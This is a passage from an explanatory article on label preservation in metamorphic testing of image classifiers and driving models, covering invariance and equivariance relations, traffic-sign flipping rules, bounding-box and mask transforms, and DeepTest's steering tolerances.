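# Label preservation when transforming or mutating test images for classifiers and driving models

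## What it means for an altered test image to keep its correct output

Label preservation means that an altered test image has the same correct output as the original image. Testers of image classifiers and driving models depend on it when they use images they have rotated, brightened, fogged or otherwise altered, because they usually reuse the original's correct output for the altered image. If the alteration has changed the correct output, the tester may count a correct response as a failure or accept a wrong one.

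An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. In its simplest form, a driving model takes a picture from a car's camera and returns a steering angle. NVIDIA's DAVE-2, released in 2016, does this with a single front-facing camera, according to *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). Both are neural networks that developers train on examples with known outputs.

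Developers measure such a model by holding back some labelled examples and counting how many it gets right. But a large and representative set of labelled images is often too expensive to collect, as Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out, and so testers make new images out of old ones. Some apply a transformation of their own choosing. Others use a test input generator, a tool that automatically makes images intended to trigger wrong outputs. Four public datasets recur in research on classifiers:

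- MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each in the centre of a black background.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds 600,000 small colour photographs of digits from house number plates, some with a neighbouring digit in view.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- ImageNet is a much larger database of photographs, and its usual version, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.4 million images in 1,000 classes such as "cat" and "pizza".

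### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Every test needs a test oracle, which is a way of deciding whether an output is right. Often it is a list of expected outputs. Chen and Tse (2021), in *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing*, define the oracle problem as having no oracle or having one that takes too much time to apply. A newly generated image meets this definition because nobody has labelled it, and labelling every such image by hand would cancel much of the saving from generating images by machine.

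Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking how several outputs relate to each other. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They noticed that testers usually ignore tests a program has passed, and proposed building new tests from them. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. The answer is hard to check on a large network, but if the links run both ways, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a. The tester can therefore run the program in both directions and compare the distances.

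The sine function has become the standard illustration. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, ask whether −0.5365 is a correct output for sin(12), with the angle in radians. Few people could tell by looking. But for every angle x it is a theorem that

sin(x) = sin(π − x)

so the tester runs the program once on 12 and once on π − 12. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing the true value of either sine. The equation is a metamorphic relation: a stated rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a stated way. Testers call the first input the source and the second the follow-up. With images, the source image is the original and the follow-up image is what the transformation makes from it.

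A program can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong, because, as Chen and Tse stress, these relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A program that returned 0 for every angle would pass the sine test. A violation is stronger evidence because it shows that at least one output is wrong, but it may not show which. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Poon and Qiu, 2021) uses the pair sin(28°) and sin(388°), which must be equal because the sine repeats every 360°. If a program returned 0.4695 for one and 0.4712 for the other, the mismatch alone would not show which output was wrong, or whether both were.

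*HOMRS* (2021) extends the idea from the sine function to images. In object detection, a relation should preserve the nature of the objects in the image. The simple transformations the paper lists include translation, rotation, shear, scaling, blurring and contrast. A tester might therefore require a classifier to give a photograph of a cat the same label before and after blurring.

The rule that an altered image keeps its correct output is much weaker than the rule for sines. No theorem guarantees that a blurred cat is still recognisable as a cat, and with enough blur it isn't. Segura and colleagues note that a metamorphic relation may have preconditions that restrict the source tests to which it applies. The relation sin(x) = sin(π − x) needs no such restriction. The image rule, however, holds only for some images at some strengths of the transformation, and almost all of the difficulty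 for the tester is in finding out which.

One way to keep an image's correct output is to make changes too small to see. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) observe that many tools do this because someone would have to inspect any visibly changed image and confirm its correct output. But invisible changes can't test how a car behaves in rain. DeepTest, a tool for driving models that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe, applies visible fog, rain, blur and rotation, and relies on metamorphic relations instead of manual labels. Its verdicts therefore depend on the assumption that the correct steering for the original image is still correct for the altered one.

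### The true label, validity and realism

Write f*(x) for the true label of an image x, meaning the correct output under the task's definition, which people usually establish. For a digit classifier f*(x) is a digit, and for a driving model it is a steering angle. Write f(x), without the star, for what the model under test actually outputs. Let T be a transformation and c its transformation parameter, the number that sets its strength, such as degrees of rotation. The follow-up image is then T_c(x), and the transformation preserves the label of x at strength c if

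f*(T_c(x)) = f*(x).

The model f does not appear in this equation. Whether a label stays correct depends on the task, the particular image and c, so running the model cannot determine it. For example, a half turn leaves most handwritten 8s as 8s but turns a 6 into a 9. Some useful tests do not need the original label to stay correct. Mirroring a road image reverses the correct steering angle, so the tester can expect the reversed angle.

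If a generator gradually lengthens the lower curve of a handwritten 5 until it closes into a loop, people will read the result as a 6. The result is a valid image of a digit, and a classifier that outputs 6 is correct, but the tester's records still list the image as a 5.

Such an image is valid but has lost its original label. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task. They need this definition because neural networks do not reject unsuitable inputs. A square root program can raise an error when given a negative number, but a classifier of animal pictures will return the name of some animal for a photograph of a car. If the generator had broken the strokes of the 5 into grey speckle, so that people could not assign it any digit, the image would have been invalid. Label preservation is stricter than validity because people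 must give the altered image the same label as the source image, not just any label from the task.

Riccio and Tonella used a single question to check both whether a generated image was valid and whether it had kept its label. They ran several test input generators on source images of the digit 5, then showed crowdworkers the results that the classifier had not labelled 5. They asked which digit each image showed, with "not a handwritten digit" (or house number) as another option. An answer of 5 meant that the image had kept its label, and any other digit meant that it was valid but had a new label. The tool Sinvad made convincing house numbers that people mostly read as some other digit, in one case a 1. Across all the tools, an average of only 38% of the valid SVHN images had kept their label, and a filter for validity would have let the rest through. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models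 for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) relies on human assessors partly because the common type of automatic validator checks whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it still has its old label.

People also hesitate over some images between the clear 5 and the clear 6. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports such images separately, as the share that human evaluators mark "Unsure" when asked whether the original class is still there. f* has no settled value for these images, so a tester who assigns one is guessing.

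Realism, or how much an image looks like a real photograph, is a separate property, and an unrealistic image can keep its label. Riccio and Tonella describe a digitally modified dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people still recognise as an animal. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* applies a stricter standard, under which stylised or cartoon-like images are arguably not valid test inputs even if the object in them is identifiable. Whether such an image is a fair test depends largely on where the model will be used. A cartoon dog is a fair test for a classifier that sorts pictures from the internet but a poor one for a classifier that will only receive camera images, though the correct label is "dog" in both cases. Zhang and colleagues find DeepTest's fog and rain artificial, and argue that unrealistic images make it difficult to tell whether an error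 comes from a flaw in the model or from an inadequate test.

### Four outcomes of a test

Suppose a model correctly classifies an image of a 5, and a tester transforms the image and expects the model to output 5 again. This expectation is an invariance relation, a metamorphic relation that requires the output to stay the same. The transformation may change the image's true label, the model's output, both, or neither.

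| True label of the follow-up image | Model's output | Tester records | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged (5) | unchanged (5) | pass | correct pass |
| unchanged (5) | changed (6) | failure | true failure |
| changed (6) | unchanged (5) | pass | missed failure |
| changed (6) | changed (6) | failure | false positive |

The tester's log contains only the two middle columns, so a true failure and a false positive look the same there. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the image or have a good argument about the transformation. Zhang and colleagues mention that adding error-inducing images to the training data can improve a driving model, but if the tester adds a false positive under its old label, the model trains on a mislabelled image, such as a 6 labelled 5.

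Missed failures get less attention, probably because nobody investigates a test that passed. A generator that keeps only the images on which the output changed will never find one, so a study that asks people to relabel its reported failures can count false positives but not missed failures.

The table does not cover some cases. If the 5 has become a 6 and the model outputs 8, the tester is right to record a failure, but only by luck, because the tester expected a 5. Riccio and Tonella would not count this as a "true misclassification", a term they reserve for valid images that have kept their label. If the image is invalid, no output is correct, and a reported failure is also a false positive.

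### Comparing with the stored label or with the earlier output

There are two ways to write the expectation that the output stays the same. The tester can compare the new output with the label on file for the source image:

f(T_c(x)) = f*(x)

or with what the model itself returned for the source image:

f(T_c(x)) = f(x).

The second comparison needs no labels, so a tester can run it on any amount of raw driving footage. Zhang and colleagues use it in *DeepRoad*. They give a driving model each original road image and a snowy or rainy version of it, and count the pair as inconsistent if the model's two steering angles differ by more than a fixed error bound.

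When the model is right about the source image, f(x) equals f*(x), so comparing the new output with the stored label gives the same result as comparing it with the earlier output. Riccio and Tonella note that generators that alter pixels directly generally start from such images. The two results can differ when the model was wrong about the source image. Suppose the source image is a faint 5 and the model outputs 3. The tester brightens the image, people still read a 5, and the model now outputs 5. This output is correct and passes the comparison with the stored label, but it counts as a violation when compared with the earlier output.

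The violation does point to a fault, just as a mismatch between sin(28°) and sin(388°) would. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) explains that metamorphic testing treats the source and follow-up inputs together as a single test. At least one input in this group did receive a wrong output. But the reported failure is a false positive if it is taken as a claim about the brightened follow-up image, so it would be a mistake to record that image as one the model gets wrong, or to conclude that brightening harms the model.

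The opposite case is worse for a tester without labels. If the model wrongly outputs 3 for both images, it passes the comparison with the earlier output, and only a check against the stored label would reveal the error. Similarly, a driving model that returned "straight ahead" for every image would pass the comparison whatever weather was added. Where the source images have labels, it makes sense to check both outputs against them. Both comparisons still require the alteration to preserve the label, because if the true label changes, a model that was right about the source image has to change its output to stay right.

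### What is in the scene and what the image shows

For digits, we can simply say that people establish f* by looking at the image. For weather, we first have to choose how to establish it. Suppose a camera image shows a pedestrian on the road, the model has to report whether a pedestrian is there, and a tester adds fog until nobody looking at the image can see one.

The scene standard bases the true label on what is present in the scene. Fog does not remove a pedestrian, so the label stays the same however dense the fog is, and an output of "empty road" is a true failure. The visible-evidence standard bases the label on what a person can make out in the image. If the fog is dense enough, the label changes to "no pedestrian visible", so "empty road" is correct and reporting it as a failure is a false positive.

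The argument for the scene standard is that the car will hit the pedestrian whether or not the camera could see anything. This standard is a problem for testing a model, however, because it makes f* a function of the scene, and the image x does not always determine its value. If the same fog is added to two photographs of a road, one with the pedestrian and one without, and the fog is thick enough, the resulting images are identical pixel for pixel but have different true labels. No model that receives only the image can be right about both. An error on one of them is therefore evidence of the limits of driving by camera in such fog, not of how well the model has learned its task.

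The visible-evidence standard keeps f* a function of the image, and people can apply it by looking, as Riccio and Tonella's crowdworkers did. But it ties the correct output to human eyesight, and a model might detect faint traces that people miss. It can also be too lenient, because a road with no visible pedestrian is not necessarily clear, and a careful driver who can see nothing slows down.

Zhang and colleagues use a relation close to the scene standard, though they do not name a standard. The road fixes the steering angle, and a change of weather should not affect that angle much. The choice of standard hardly matters in light rain, because a person can still see where the road goes. It starts to matter when the weather covers the lane markings and the edge of the road, which can easily happen in heavy snow and hard rain, the two conditions they generated.

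The scene standard makes sense only for transformations that imitate another view of the same scene, such as fog or dusk. The change that turned the 5 into a 6 doesn't do that. Although the original writer wrote a 5, nobody would fault a classifier for reading the altered image as a 6.

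## Deciding whether the correct output stays the same or changes in a known way

The correct output for an altered image may be the old label, or it may be a different label that follows from the old one. One equation covers both cases:

f*(T_c(x)) = g_c(f*(x))

Here g_c is a rule that maps the source image's true label to the follow-up image's true label. If g_c leaves every label unchanged, the equation becomes the condition for label preservation, and the tester has an invariance relation. If g_c changes labels in a known way, as when mirroring a road image reverses the steering angle, the tester has an equivariance relation. The rule can depend on the strength c of the transformation. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, but rotating it by 5 degrees leaves it a 6.

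Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, study the same equation for a different purpose. They ask what happens if a network's output, by design, cannot change when the image is turned upside down, but the true labels do not have this symmetry. They distinguish three cases, which can be illustrated with digits. The symmetry is correct for a 0, which becomes another 0. It is incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9 and so occurs in the data under a different label. It is extrinsic for a 4, which becomes a shape that does not occur in the data.

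A tester who turns images of digits upside down can keep the label for a 0 and should change the label for a 6 to 9. The tester should probably leave out an upside-down 4, because it is not a digit as people write it. However, an image that is absent from the data can still have a clear label. For example, few photographs show a dog upside down, but people would still call it a dog.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a network with an incorrect symmetry has a minimum error. In one of their examples, a transformation swaps two images that have different true labels. One image makes up 30% of the data and the other 40%. The network must give both the same output, so its best option is the label of the more common image, which makes it wrong 30% of the time. Any model that satisfies a wrong invariance relation on every image also has at least this minimum error, so a developer who keeps retraining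 until no violations remain could make the model worse.

### Writing the relation class by class

The tester can work out g_c in four steps:

1. List what the correct output depends on under the task's definition.
2. Ask whether the transformation alters anything on that list. If it doesn't, g_c changes nothing.
3. If it does, go through the classes one at a time and decide which label people would give the altered image.
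4. Enter that label in g_c, or exclude the class if no label fits.

An animal's species label depends on its body shape and markings, not the direction it faces, so Chen and colleagues require a classifier to give the same species for a lion and its mirror image. A digit's label depends on the arrangement of its strokes, which mirroring can alter, so in their MNIST experiment they mirrored only 0, 1 and 8, whose shapes are symmetrical. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) also treats flipping as safe for ordinary photographs of objects but unsafe for digits and text.

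Wildandyawan and Nishi (2020), in *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring*, observe that an object's structure decides its identity, yet their transformation changes that structure by lengthening the strokes of digits. They made 3,906 images from ten printed digits, kept the original labels, and reported no check of whether people still read the same digits. Three classifiers of very different sizes misread 38.8%, 39.0% and 38.8% of these images. Their error rates differed more on images altered by blur, noise, rotation and similar changes, ranging from 21.3% to 26.8%. The nearly equal rates on the stretched digits would be expected if many of them had become other digits, because every good classifier would then be marked wrong on the same images. Another possible explanation is that the images were equally hard for all three classifiers, and only human labels could settle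 the question.

Checking each class separately matters because one rule rarely suits them all. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, trained several classifiers on 7,292 photographs of 14 types of traffic sign. When they added flipped copies under the original labels, recognition performance fell by 6.78%, which they attributed mainly to asymmetric signs. The "no parking" sign has one diagonal bar and the "no stopping" sign has two crossed bars. After training on "no parking" signs with the bar running either way, one model had learned a pattern for "no parking" with two crossed bars and confused the two signs more often. This was a training experiment, but a tester who flips the same signs and expects the original labels makes the same mistake in the test oracle.

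### Digits, traffic signs and traffic lights

For digits turned by 180 degrees, g_c maps 0 to 0, 8 to 8, 6 to 9 and 9 to 6. It is undefined for 3, 4 and 7. For 1, 2 and 5, whether the label still holds depends on the handwriting. A 1 written as a single stroke still looks like a 1 after the turn, but a 1 with a long upstroke may not, and only some people's 2s and 5s keep their labels. No single rule fits every image in these classes, so the tester must either inspect each image or leave the class out.

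Traffic signs are easier because every sign in a class has the same design. The code behind Staravoitau's *Traffic Sign Classification with a Convolutional Network* (2018) contains flipping rules for a German dataset with 43 classes, and notebook.community's *German Traffic Sign Classification* reproduces them. When flipped, images in some classes keep their label, and images in others take the label of a paired class. The code does not flip the rest. According to *traffic signs*, the project's page on GitHub, these rules increased the training set from 39,209 images to 63,538. The table below applies the same reasoning to six of the classes. "None" means the result is not a sign in the dataset.

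| Source sign | Mirrored left to right | Mirrored top to bottom | Turned by 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road (plain diamond) | priority road | priority road | priority road |
| No entry (horizontal bar on a disc) | no entry | no entry | no entry |
| Ahead only (upward arrow) | ahead only | none | none |
| Turn left ahead | turn right ahead | none | none |
| Speed limit 30 | none | speed limit 30 | none |
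| End of all limits (diagonal lines) | none | none | end of all limits |

A mirrored "turn left" sign is a valid "turn right" sign, so the tester can use it with the new label. A mirrored 30 sign has a backward 3 after the 0, and a mirrored 80 sign reads as 08. People may guess the original sign, but no road authority puts up signs like these, so the tester should exclude them. A 30 sign flipped top to bottom keeps its label, because the upper and lower halves of a 3 and a 0 are nearly mirror images.

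People who draw up such tables disagree. dnkirill (2017), a GitHub user, made one for the same 43 classes and left the row for the 30 sign blank. The row for the roundabout sign, which shows three arrows following each other round a circle, is also blank, whereas Staravoitau's code keeps that sign's label after a half turn. The turned arrows still run in the same direction but sit at different points on the circle. It makes sense to leave doubtful cells empty, because a wrong entry produces false positives and missed failures on every image of the class, while leaving out a usable entry only reduces the number of test images.

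A road scene can contain several signs or markings, so a tester should drop the scene if even one object that affects the output has no valid mirrored label. *CeyMo* (2021), a dataset of road markings, uses flipped images to turn right arrows into left arrows, but it does not flip any image with a "bus lane", "cycle lane" or "slow" marking, since these lose their meaning when mirrored.

Changing the hue can leave an image with no settled true label. On the usual colour wheel, red is at 0 degrees and green is at 120, so shifting every hue by 120 degrees turns a red traffic light green. The red lamp is at the top of an upright traffic light, so the altered image shows a green lamp lit in the top position. A person could read this as "go" from the colour or "stop" from the position. g_c therefore cannot reliably map "stop" to "go", and the tester should exclude the image. A shift small enough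 to leave the lamp plainly red preserves the label.

Colour matters much less for most traffic signs than for traffic lights. Staravoitau's classifier used only greyscale images and labelled 99.33% of the 12,630 test images correctly, so shape and brightness are nearly always enough to tell the 43 sign classes apart. In a greyscale image of a traffic light, only the position of the lit lamp would show which signal it is giving.

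### Bounding boxes and segmentation masks

An object detector returns a class and a bounding box, an upright rectangle, for each object it finds. The rule g_c has to change both where necessary: mirroring a street scene moves the box around a "turn left" sign and also changes its class. Let a box have left edge x, top edge y, width w and height h, in an image of width W. After a left-to-right flip,

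new left edge = W − x − w

and the other three numbers stay the same. The old right edge, x + w, has become the new left edge. In an image 640 pixels wide, a box with left edge 100 and width 50 moves to left edge 490. If the tester forgot to subtract w, the expected box would start at 540, exactly where the correct one ends. The two would not overlap at all, and the test would report a failure for a perfect detection.

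Some programs store the corners (x1, y1) and (x2, y2) instead. The flipped box is then (W − x2, y1, W − x1, y2), the formula in *Forehead ROI Localization under Real-World Imaging Degradations via Cross-View Pseudo-Labeling* (2026). Individual pixels are numbered from 0, so pixel x moves to W − x − 1, as in *iDETEX* (2025). Mixing the two conventions shifts a box by one pixel, which matters for a distant sign ten pixels wide but hardly matters for a car that fills half the image.

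Detectors also move their boxes slightly from one image to the next, and *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) rejects exact equality as too strict for this reason. The standard alternative is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

In an example from *VerifIoU* (2024), boxes with areas of 6 and 9 share an area of 1, so their IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14. Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1. Testers count two boxes as a match if their IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. If a box is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, its IoU with the original box is (1 − s)/(1 + s). With a threshold of 0.5, the two boxes therefore still match if the shift is less than a third of the width.

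This tolerance causes trouble when the tester has no stored boxes and compares the detector's two outputs with each other. Suppose the detector's box is a quarter of its width too far left in the source image, and its box in the follow-up image, once mapped back, is a quarter of its width too far right. Each box has an IoU of 0.6 with the true box and would pass, but the IoU between the two is only 0.33, so the pair fails. As with class labels, checking both outputs against stored boxes avoids the problem. Without stored boxes, the tester has to loosen the threshold to allow for two errors.

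Rotation is harder to handle than flipping because a rotated box has sloping sides, while most detectors return upright boxes. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) rotates the boxes along with the images in tests on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a public dataset for object detection. Drawing an upright box around a rotated one makes it too large. If a ball fits in a box 100 pixels square and the image is turned by 45 degrees, the ball still fits in a box of that size, but an upright box around the rotated box is 141 pixels square. A perfect detection would have an IoU of only 0.5 with that larger box. The tester can avoid this by rotating the object's outline and fitting a new box around it, or by using only quarter turns.

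A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or pavement, to every pixel, and the resulting map of classes is its mask. If the transformation moves pixels, the tester applies the same movement to the mask:

f*(T_c(x)) = T_c(f*(x))

If the transformation only changes brightness or colour, the segmentation mask stays the same. When rotating or resizing a mask, the tester must copy the class of the nearest pixel. Averaging neighbouring values, as image programs usually do with colours, can produce the wrong class. For example, if 1 stands for road, 2 for pavement and 3 for car, averaging a road pixel with a car pixel gives pavement. Areas that the rotation leaves empty need an "ignore" value so that they do not affect the model's score. If the tester mirrors the image, classes that name a side, such as "left lane", also have to swap. The tester can then compute IoU for each class by counting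 pixels instead of measuring boxes.

### Relations that fix only a direction or a subset

Sometimes the tester can rule out certain outputs without knowing the exact correct one. The rule then gives a set of allowed outputs, G_c, in place of a single label:

f*(T_c(x)) ∈ G_c(f*(x))

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, illustrate a subset relation with a program that finds lesions in a medical image I. If the tester attaches an independent piece of image to make I′, the program should still find everything it found before:

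detect(I) ⊆ detect(I′)

The tester does not need to know what the added piece contains, but the relation cannot catch a false detection inside it. A similar relation works when the tester pastes a car into a street scene, provided the car does not cover anything the detector should find. A direction relation only requires the output to move one way, or not to move the other way. For example, if the tester pastes in another pedestrian, the number of pedestrians detected should not fall. Direction relations are also useful for testing a car's speed, because people can often tell that the car should slow down but not by how much.

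Valle and colleagues tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and control a robot arm. They compared the paths of the arm before and after a change, using the Fréchet distance, a measure of how far apart two paths are when someone follows both from start to finish. Their relations follow two patterns. In the consistency pattern, the path should stay within a distance δ of the original when the tester replaces the verb with a synonym, slightly changes the lighting or adds an irrelevant object. In the variation pattern, the path has to change. After "Don't pick the apple" replaces "Pick the apple", the distance should be at least δ. If the tester moves the target object by a distance |Δp|, the distance d between the paths should satisfy

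α|Δp| ≤ d ≤ β|Δp|

where α and β set the smallest and largest acceptable response.

These variation relations are weak. If its path changed enough, an arm could satisfy the first even if it ignored the instruction not to pick the apple and knocked the apple off the table. The second limits the size of the change but not its direction, so an arm could satisfy it while moving away from the object's new position.

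The choice of the threshold δ also had a large effect on the results. Valle and colleagues ran 9,320 follow-up tests, all starting from tasks the robot had completed successfully. At thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, about 77%, 48% and 25% of the tests violated the relations. Valle and colleagues had chosen these thresholds near the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile of distances in a preliminary analysis, so rates of roughly this size were expected and mostly reflect the choice of threshold. They also caution that a violation is not necessarily a failure of the task.

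Adding an irrelevant object produced the highest violation rate for most models and tasks. But the added object was only 0.1 metres from the target, so a robot arm may need to go around it. If so, the correct path has changed and the violation is a false positive.

### Relations for finding bugs in the training program

Early work on image classifiers also used relations that do not depend on what people see. In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) looked for coding mistakes in the programs that train and run classifiers. In one relation, they rearranged the red, green and blue values in every training and test image and retrained the network. The first layer multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds the results. Rearranging the weights in the same way gives the same sum, so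 a correct program should produce very similar test results. In another relation, they rotated every image by a multiple of 90 degrees or swapped its rows and columns, and again retrained the network.

Label preservation does not matter here, because the network learns the altered images under their original labels. A network trained only on upside-down digits would learn to call an upside-down 6 a 6, so even a half turn would not make it confuse 6 with 9. If the network were trained on upright digits and only the test images were turned upside down, the test would need the table of labels.

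Dwarakanath and colleagues checked their relations by putting bugs into two programs, one bug at a time. The relations caught 20 of the 28 bugs (71%). They caught all 12 in a digit classifier, where the same six bugs appeared in two versions of the program, and 8 of 16 in ResNet, a neural network that classified CIFAR-10 images. They caught none of the ResNet bugs that changed the network's architecture. Each retraining run took about 10 hours on a tenth of the dataset, and the experiments used 163 days of computing time.

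One of their relations works on a trained model without retraining. The ResNet program subtracts each image's mean pixel value and divides by the standard deviation before classifying it. If a tester multiplies every pixel by a positive constant k, the constant cancels:

(kx − mean(kx)) / sd(kx) = (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

The output must therefore stay the same, whether or not the image still looks natural. This holds exactly only if the multiplied values stay intact. An ordinary image file cannot store values above 255, so saving a strongly brightened image caps its brightest pixels at that value, and the constant no longer cancels.

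### Interpolation, filled borders and the round-trip control

Other transformations also damage images in ways not covered by their mathematical definitions. A mirror flip or a quarter turn of a square image only moves pixels. After a turn of 10 degrees, most of the new pixels fall between old ones, so the program has to interpolate, usually by taking a weighted average of the nearest old pixels. This blurs fine detail, such as the thin strokes of a small digit.

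Rotation also pushes the corners of the image out of the frame and leaves empty corners behind. If a square image turns by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees about its centre, the share of the original that remains in view is

2 / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)

At 15 degrees this is about 90%, so the program loses a tenth of the original image and has to fill in a tenth of the new one. Some programs fill the gaps with black. notebook.community's notebook, which rotates signs by up to 15 degrees by default, repeats the edge pixels, which can leave streaks. People ignore black corners and streaks, so the label usually stays correct, but they may affect a model's output. The tester would then blame the angle for an error that the filling caused. Cropping can also change the label if it removes an object near a corner.

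A round-trip control measures how much of the effect comes from this damage. Let R_c be a rotation by c degrees. The tester rotates the image by c, rotates the result back by the same angle, and runs the model on

R_−c(R_c(x))

An image rotated by 10 degrees and then back is the source image at its original angle, apart from the damage done by the two rotations. If the model's output after this round trip differs from its output on the source image, the angle cannot be the reason. Suppose the model's output changes on 80 of 1,000 images after a 10-degree rotation, and on 25 of those 80 it also changes after the round trip. The other 55 are reasonable evidence that the model is sensitive to the angle. For the 25, the tester cannot separate the effect of the angle from that of the damage. Subtracting the total number of round-trip changes from 80 would be wrong, because some of them may occur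 on images that passed the ordinary rotation test.

The round-trip control tends to overstate the blur because it is interpolated twice and the test image only once. The filled areas also have different shapes in the two images. To remove the effect of the borders, the tester can cover everything outside a centred circle with the same grey in the source, rotated and round-trip images. The largest such circle covers 79% of a square image, and its contents stay in the frame at any rotation. The tester then has to run the model again on the covered source image, since the grey border might change the output.

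Mirroring an image twice should return exactly the original pixels and labels. "Turn left" becomes "turn right" and then "turn left" again, and a box's left edge returns to W − (W − x − w) − w = x. Any difference means the tester's code has a bug.

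## Writing pass and fail rules for steering and speed

A steering angle can be slightly off and still keep the car safely in its lane, whereas a digit classifier's output is either right or wrong. The angle recorded as correct for a road image is usually the human driver's steering angle when the image was taken, and drivers constantly make small corrections. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, examined the angles recorded for 5,614 images from a Udacity driving competition. Angles above 3 degrees marked real curves, while smaller fluctuations came from the driver's natural behaviour, even on straight road.

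For steering, f*(x) is a range of acceptable angles, and the recorded angle is one point in that range. As with a detector's boxes, exact equality is too strict, because almost every follow-up image would violate it and most of those violations would be false positives. If the tester allows a wide margin, a model can steer badly and still pass, which is a missed failure. The tester therefore needs to set a tolerance and justify its size.

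### DeepTest's two thresholds

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built DeepTest, describe this trade-off and set the tolerance from the model's own accuracy. They tested three models that had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity competition: Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each returns the angle of the front wheels, from −25 to 25 degrees, divided by 25 so that it lies between −1 and 1. DeepTest alters the road images in these ways:

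- shifting the picture along both axes by 10 to 100 pixels
- enlarging it by a factor of 1.5 to 6
- shearing it horizontally by a factor of 0.1 to 1.0
- rotating it by 3 to 30 degrees
- multiplying pixel values by 1.2 to 3.0 (contrast) or adding 10 to 100 to them (brightness)
- blurring it with one of four filters
- adding rain or fog with Photoshop effects.

A guided search also stacks randomly chosen transformations and keeps an image if it activates neurons that earlier images did not.

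For each altered image, DeepTest compares the model's new output with the human driver's angle for the source image. The output passes if

(f(T_c(x)) − f*(x))² ≤ λ · MSE

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − f*(x))² over the original images. The tester chooses λ. With λ = 1, an altered image may be as far off as the model typically is on unaltered ones. One consequence is that a less accurate model gets an easier test: Epoch's MSE was 0.10 and Rambo's 0.05, so Epoch could deviate about 40% further before DeepTest reported a failure.

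Taking the square root of λ · MSE and multiplying by 25 converts the tolerance to degrees. Tian and colleagues give Chauffeur's MSE as 0.06, so at λ = 5, the setting for their main results, the tolerance is √0.30 × 25 = 13.7 degrees. That is more than half of the wheels' full range to one side. However, Ul Haq and colleagues list Chauffeur's competition score as a root mean square error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) of 0.058. If the 0.06 is an RMSE, the tolerance is only 3.4 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues also found no explicit statement of the unit used for the recorded angles, so they followed Tian and colleagues in reading 1 as 25 degrees. The table gives both versions, with the number of violations that DeepTest reported across all three models.

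| λ | Chauffeur's tolerance if 0.06 is the MSE | If 0.06 is the RMSE | Simple transformations (ε = 0.03) | Rain | Fog | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 1.5° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 8.7° | 2.1° | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 3.4° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 4.7° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

For the simple transformations, raising λ from 1 to 5 removes almost 99% of the violations. A count of "erroneous behaviours" therefore means little unless the tester also states the tolerance in degrees.

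The ε in the table belongs to a second threshold. Tian and colleagues recognised that after a rotation of 30 degrees the correct steering angle may have changed, so they kept a simple transformation at a given strength only if

|MSE on the transformed images − MSE on the originals| ≤ ε

They did not apply this filter to rain and fog, which they assumed should leave the steering unchanged. They also did not apply it to the guided search, where they could not separate the effects of the stacked transformations.

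The filter uses the model's error to decide whether the label has changed, but a large error can have two causes. The transformation may have changed the correct angle, or the model may handle the transformation badly, which is what the tester wants to find out. With an MSE of 0.06 and ε = 0.03, the filter keeps a transformation only if the model's mean squared error on the transformed images is at most 0.09. At λ = 5, an image is a violation if its squared error exceeds 0.30. If more than 30% of the images exceeded that, the mean would be above 0.09 and the filter would discard the transformation. A model with squared errors above 0.30 on half of all slightly blurred images would therefore produce no violation reports for blur.

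At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures. Tian and colleagues checked them and judged 130 (2.1%) to be false positives. The rate was higher for the simple transformations (27 of 330, 8.2%) and the guided search (46 of 820, 5.6%) than for rain (23 of 741, 3.1%) and fog (34 of 4,448, 0.8%). The overall rate mostly reflects the Rambo model in fog, which produced 4,112 of the failures.

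One would also expect a low rate from such a wide tolerance, because only large errors exceed it. Tian and colleagues call their check subjective and approximate, though all of them reviewed the images and agreed on the false positives. They did not report a similar check of the images that passed, so the number of missed failures is unknown.

### When the view of the road shifts

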